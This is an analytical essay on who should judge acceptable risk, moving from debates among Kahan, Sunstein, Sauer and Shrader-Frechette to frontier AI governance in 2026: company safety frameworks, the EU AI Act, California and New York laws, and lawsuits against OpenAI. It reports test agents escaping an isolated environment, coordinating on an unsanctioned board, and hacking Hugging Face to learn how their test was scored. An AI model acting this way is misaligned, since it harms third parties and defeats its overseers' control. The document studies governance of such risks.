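The legal scholar Dan Kahan, with Slovic and others, attacked Sunstein directly in *Fear of Democracy* (2005). They argue that people form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society. For example, people who admire business leaders and free markets tend to think pollution is fairly harmless, while those who distrust them tend to think it is dangerous. This would explain why beliefs about unrelated dangers go together. Americans who doubt that humans are warming the climate are also more likely to think that nuclear power is safe and gun control unnecessary, which is hard to explain if people are merely careless with numbers.

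Kahan later tested the idea in an experiment, which the Cultural Cognition Project traces to the dispute with Sunstein. More than 1,000 Americans saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the large number 223 makes the cream look effective. Most participants got this wrong, and those who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics.

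Other participants saw the same figures relabeled as the effect of gun control on crime. Being good with numbers now helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Liberals tended to find the right answer when the figures showed that gun control had reduced crime, and conservatives when they showed that crime had increased. Simply encouraging people to think harder might therefore make them disagree more.

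Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of limited rationality. This seems right about matters of fact, since people who misread a table because of their politics have still misread it. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews pervade experts' assessments as well, and that a democracy can't simply dismiss the public's. But they conceded that a democracy need not respect every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken.

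One way to separate values from factual mistakes is to ask what people would want if they accepted the facts. Suppose a group wants to ban a chemical because it wrongly believes, against the evidence, that the chemical causes cancer. If the group would drop its demand once it accepted the evidence, a regulator who ignores the demand doesn't override the group's values. If the group would still want the ban because it dislikes the chemical industry, the demand does reflect a value, but that dislike doesn't justify restricting a harmless activity. The regulator has more reason to heed a group that accepts the odds of a reactor accident and still cares more about one large disaster than many small ones.

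Nobody can observe what people would want if they had different beliefs. Cost-benefit analysts try to infer it from what people pay for safety, but these payments can reflect the same mistakes as the votes, as the electric shock experiment shows. It may be better to let a sample of the people exposed question experts with different views and then say what they want. Such a group can still be unrepresentative or defer to its most confident members, but its members will have heard the evidence.

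### Property rights and courts

Some libertarians don't want either voters or agencies to decide. They hold that people own themselves and their property, that others may not use force against either, and that courts protect these rights. In *Imposed Risk Controversies*, Sauer accepts much of this but points out that it doesn't settle what to do about risk, which may never lead to force. In one example, trucks carrying drums marked "toxic" keep driving into the woods on a farm that sits above a region's drinking water. The new owner refuses to explain and has put up guard dogs. The drums may be empty or safely stored, so nobody has clearly violated any rights, but the neighbors can't reasonably be expected to wait until they are poisoned.

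Sauer would have courts apply a fixed numerical standard. A neighbor could have an activity stopped if it gave them at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious injury each year. If the chance were 1 in 10 million or less, the neighbor would have no legal remedy. Around 1 in a million, the two sides should compromise. The limits would not depend on the neighbor's age, health or values.

The neighbor would first have to persuade a judge with technical expertise that there are reasonable grounds for concern. If the neighbor failed, they would pay the modest cost of the hearing. If they succeeded, the burden of proof would shift to the farm's owner, who would have to convince a panel of experts and pay both sides' reasonable costs. An owner could avoid much of this by publishing credible evidence beforehand or by buying insurance from a company with a record of good judgment. An owner using a new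 technology could start on a small scale in a remote place.

This system has advantages over both self-assessment and regulation. The people in danger can start a case themselves, without waiting for an agency to act, and an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. But the system still relies on experts, who sit on the panel, and on value judgments. Sauer simply contends that imposing a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury would be disrespectful and that a 1 in 100,000 chance over a lifetime is trivial.

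In a comment published with the article, the economist James Johnston objected that the standard leaves out the size of the damage. Like other limits on individual risk, it would be no stricter for a plant that could destroy a whole city than for one that endangers a single neighbor. Johnston also doubted that anyone could know the risks and damages well enough for the system to work. That is a serious problem for a court choosing between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and equally serious for a regulator.

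### Can estimating and accepting be separated?

A natural compromise is to let experts estimate the probability and let the public set the limit. Engineers might calculate that a dam has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing each year, while the people living below it decide to accept no more than 1 in 100,000. The engineers' opinion of what is acceptable would count no more than anyone else's, and the residents' decision wouldn't change the chance of failure. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a similar distinction between risk assessment, which is mainly scientific, and risk management, which also involves politics and economics. The committee did not think the two had to be handled by separate agencies.

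The division works well if both sides agree on what they are measuring, but often they don't. Between 1950 and 1970, US coal mining became safer measured by accidental deaths per million tons of coal, but more dangerous measured by accidental deaths per thousand miners. The two measures diverged because machines greatly increased how much coal each miner produced. Both are accurate. A mining company might prefer the first and a miner's family the second, and a statistician can't tell from the data alone which one should count as the risk of coal mining.

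When experts choose how strong the evidence must be before they call a chemical harmful, they weigh one group's losses against another's before anyone has asked the public for a limit on the risk. Suppose a chemical doubles a rat's chance of a tumor from 10% to 20%, and toxicologists who don't know this compare 50 exposed rats with 50 unexposed ones. If they follow the convention of raising a false alarm about a harmless chemical only 5% of the time, they will miss the doubling about 60% of the time. If they allow false alarms 20% of the time, they will miss it only about 30% of the time. A false alarm hurts the manufacturer and its customers, while a miss hurts whoever breathes the chemical.

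The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because how much evidence they need before accepting a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report the probability of each possibility and leave the decision to others, without accepting or rejecting anything themselves. This is good advice for the rat study, because the toxicologists can publish how many rats had tumors and how much the true rates might differ from those in the study.

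Jeffrey's reply doesn't remove every value judgment, because the toxicologists must still choose a method for estimating the risk to people on low doses from results in rats on high ones. In a 1978 National Academy of Sciences report on the sweetener saccharin, estimates of the extra bladder cancer cases among Americans over a 70-year period ranged from less than one to more than a million, depending on the method. Experts could in principle give a probability to each method, but when the evidence barely favors one over another, the result depends largely on how cautious they choose to be.

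In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette rejects the idea that experts can evaluate risks without values, but she also rejects the conclusion that every evaluation is therefore as good as any other. She argues that an evaluation can be objective if it stands up to criticism from people with different interests and to tests against what happens. A company's report that only its own staff have read hasn't met the first condition, even if every number in it is right.

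Shrader-Frechette thinks objectivity needs democratic procedure. She would fund people on different sides of a dispute to produce competing assessments and have them argue in public before a decision. She would give more weight to the opinions of experts whose earlier predictions had proved accurate. When the evidence leaves real doubt, she would generally rather risk restricting a harmless technology than risk permitting a harmful one, since the public usually has less information and money than the companies and has a stronger claim to protection.

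Her procedure is slow and expensive, and well-funded groups could use it to prolong a dispute. It is hard to justify for a barbecue or a new brand of paint. It is much easier to justify when a mistake would kill many people who had no say in the decision, and when the first assessment comes from somebody who expects to profit.

Experts and the public can divide the work, but the public, or people who answer to it, should help decide which harms to count and which kind of error to avoid before the experts finish their estimate. Otherwise the experts may decide much of what counts as acceptable risk without noticing. In the rat study, the people exposed to the chemical could choose a false-alarm rate of 20% before the experiment, and the toxicologists would then count the tumors.

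## Who judges the risks of frontier AI today

The company that builds a frontier AI model usually estimates the model's dangers, sets the limit on acceptable danger, decides whether the model is within that limit, and sells the model. Officials in Europe and the United States began to use or claim new powers over such models in 2026, and plaintiffs in two lawsuits filed in November are asking California judges to intervene. But American and European laws generally do not require developers to get official approval before training or releasing a new model.

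### What the companies decide themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, a board committee oversees them, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

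OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but doesn't state what probability it would accept. A 1 in 10 chance of killing 5,000 people comes to 500 expected deaths, and a 1 in a million chance comes to 0.005. An outsider can't tell from the wording where between these two levels OpenAI would set its limit.

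The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that early evidence suggested its next model, Astra, might reach that level in hacking. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and released Astra that fall.

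OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing bad news about its own product and paying for safeguards. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI had written the threshold, decided when Astra crossed it, chosen the safeguards and judged them good enough, and it was rewriting the framework at the same time.

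Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. It dropped that flat promise in the version released in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Even if this is sincere, it makes the decision to stop depend on Anthropic's own credence that AI can be built safely.

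Google DeepMind's framework lists "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, a body within the company reviews the safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, and decides whether it is good enough for general release. For misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, DeepMind has described the levels as exploratory and attached no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

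### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyze and treat risks, and how they govern the process. Two researchers split the criteria between them and gave each framework initial scores from 0% to 100%. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

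Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and the lowest score was 8%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unattainable criteria alone don't explain the low scores.

The companies scored especially low on risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Meta did best because it described the catastrophes it wants to prevent. xAI gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but no tolerance for losing control of a model. None of the twelve companies stated a risk tolerance that combined a severity with a probability.

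No company explained how it had arrived at its risk tolerance. Nearly all scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input, and DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and industry forums. The people exposed to the risk therefore had almost no documented part in setting the tolerance. All twelve companies also scored 0% on promising not to interfere with external evaluators' findings.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one that publishes little. Meta scored 21% and DeepMind 20%, but another project that also counted other safety work gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. The evaluation covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the current one.

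Nobody can show that a company has broken a vague framework. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment. Agents running on those models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main goal seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

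Hugging Face, a third party to this experiment, was the first to notice the danger. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the attack lasted about two and a half days. The complaint cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. OpenAI has since told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That count doesn't show how serious each incident was, but it suggests the attack was not a freak event.

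OpenAI had a reason to remove some safeguards for the test. Testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to, and a company that doesn't know what its model can do may release something worse. But without those safeguards, everyone else's safety depended on the isolation of the test environment and the people watching it. The attack also happened before any release, and most safety rules concentrate on the release stage.

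### Whose judgment the law relies on

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Under the code, a provider writes its own criteria for when each risk is acceptable, normally in terms of what a model can do. It must add a safety margin and explain its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. The provider makes the first judgment of whether the risks meet the criteria, and it may go ahead only if they do.

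Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to overrule that judgment. It can evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers such escapes.

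California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on the developer. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The law sets no maximum risk, and a developer that promises less in its framework has fewer commitments it could violate. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold for large developers.

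Legislators in California and New York tried to impose something closer to the reasonable person standard. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned releasing models that create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to replace the ban with rules on disclosure and incident reports, similar to California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

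The federal government has moved toward having officials judge the risks, but without a public test for them to apply. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

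| Rule | Whose judgment comes first | Test of acceptable risk | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The developer's | The developer's own thresholds | The company's leaders |
| EU AI Act | The developer's | The developer's criteria, which officials can reject | The European Commission |
| California's SB-53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | The developer's | None beyond the developer's published framework | Nobody, though the state can seek fines |
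| US federal practice | An official's | None published | The Commerce Department, as in June 2026 |
| Negligence law | A court's, usually after harm | What a reasonable developer would have done | A court, but rarely in advance |

The federal approach protects people better than self-assessment if the officials judge well. But as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. If the test is secret, nobody can defend it to the people exposed to the risk, and developers can't plan around it or show that officials applied it more harshly to a company they disliked.

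### What courts could add

Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused the harm. Hugging Face would have a fairly simple case, because OpenAI's agents attacked it without a human criminal intervening. A family would have a harder case if a terrorist used a chatbot to plan an attack that killed their relative, because the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the death and could have learned the same things elsewhere.

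Judges would also have to decide what a reasonable developer does in a young industry. OpenAI's spokesperson has complained that California is singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. But common practice isn't a complete defense, as the case of the tugs without radios showed. If nobody yet knows how to contain such agents, a reasonable developer might postpone the test.

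Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the development of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Weil would also add punitive damages when a small accident reveals a risk of one too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose one AI escape does $1 trillion of damage for every 999 that do $10 million each. A developer that expected to pay an extra $1 billion or so for each small escape would have to take the large one into account. But the court would need to know the ratio of small escapes to large ones, and informed people disagree about that ratio for AI.

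Europe has adopted a more modest version. From December 9, 2026, a revised EU directive applies strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. This test depends on the public's reasonable expectations, not on the developer's beliefs. However, the directive doesn't compensate companies, and it applies to products on the market, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face.

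California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Judges decide what is unreasonable partly by weighing the gravity of the harm against the social value of the conduct. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order could control a continuing danger before it injures anyone, which an ordinary negligence suit seldom allows.

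California mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office, though the state accuses it of stonewalling. The court has not yet tested these claims. Foreseeability looks like a strong charge, since OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for years. The claim that OpenAI broke its policies depends on internal documents.

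Four days earlier, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, had asked for much more. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The practices they call unlawful include self-improving AI systems and the development of superintelligence, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

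The nonprofits rely heavily on what the companies' own leaders have said. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. An executive who gives such a figure and continues anyway sounds a little like Menlove, who said he would chance it. But Amodei's phrase doesn't specify a harm, and his figure covers the future of AI as a whole, not the risk added by one company's next model. If courts treated such remarks as proof, executives would also learn to keep their estimates private.

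The nonprofits face other obstacles. They must show that they have suffered a loss, which they say was having to divert resources from other work. They also want a single trial judge to weigh AI's possible cures against its possible catastrophes for everyone on Earth. A judge is more independent than a developer, but has no special expertise in either subject and hears mainly from the parties to the case. California's narrower request, to make one company contain its tests, is closer to what courts usually do.

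### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei wants legislation to take some of these decisions away from developers, including Anthropic. In his November essay, he proposes required risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules to pace development as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed giving officials the power to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk.

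Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models. If so, an outside judge can make models safer by demanding better safeguards, as well as forbid the most dangerous ones. A rule that applies to all developers would also help a cautious company, which loses business to its rivals if it slows down alone. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them badly underestimates the danger and proceeds, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

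David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term usually describes an agency that ends up serving the companies it regulates. Critics had raised similar worries about Amodei's first essay in September. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) said that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" around the companies already there. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but says Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

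A waiting period shows how the moat might work. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of a rival and both must wait 75 days at the same stage. Anthropic's lead shrinks to 15 days while it waits, then returns to 90 when the rival has to wait. The rule keeps Anthropic from losing ground by being careful, but doesn't extend its lead. Fixed costs are a more serious problem, since a small company can't spread the price of audits over billions of dollars in sales. In its June plan, Anthropic tries to avoid this by covering only large developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations as one condition and $500 million in AI revenue as an alternative test of size alongside it.

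Amodei's stake in the outcome is a good reason to let other people write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. Sacks's charge would be stronger if the companies could choose their regulators or outlast them. In June, at least, the government showed that it could take Anthropic's best models off the market.

Karpf objected more specifically that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, which the monitoring in the September essay lacked. The November plan partly answers this by giving officials the power to block training. For now, though, the evaluators work by invitation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR and three other organizations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.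 These evaluators can find dangers that OpenAI has missed and tell the public, but without legal authority they can't stop a release.

Other critics think the plan does too little. The nonprofits behind the November lawsuit want a general pause, which Amodei opposes as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. President Trump has so far preferred to let companies regulate themselves, though he has shown some openness to more guardrails.

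### Asking everyone else

An official or a judge can restrain a developer without anyone asking the people exposed to the risk whether they accept it. Attempts to consult the public have mostly concerned smaller questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a test model on the results. The participants had no say in whether Anthropic should build a more powerful chatbot.

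A public statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it. The signatures show that many people object, but the signers were self-selected, and the statement didn't specify how to measure public buy-in.

Elections are a fairer way to bind people to a decision. In November 2026 the Democrats won back control of the US Congress, and Swenson reports that they stress the need to regulate AI. Their victory is closer to the collective consent Häggström had in mind than anything he saw in 2025. But Americans were also voting on many other issues, and they make up only about 4% of the people a global catastrophe would kill.

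International agreements could in principle give everyone else a say. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognized that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they set no limit on the risk. The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the Call contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

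Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The UN's members include the governments of nearly everyone exposed to these risks, although many of those governments don't answer to voters. The governments' consent would still be worth more than a developer's assurance, if they could refuse.
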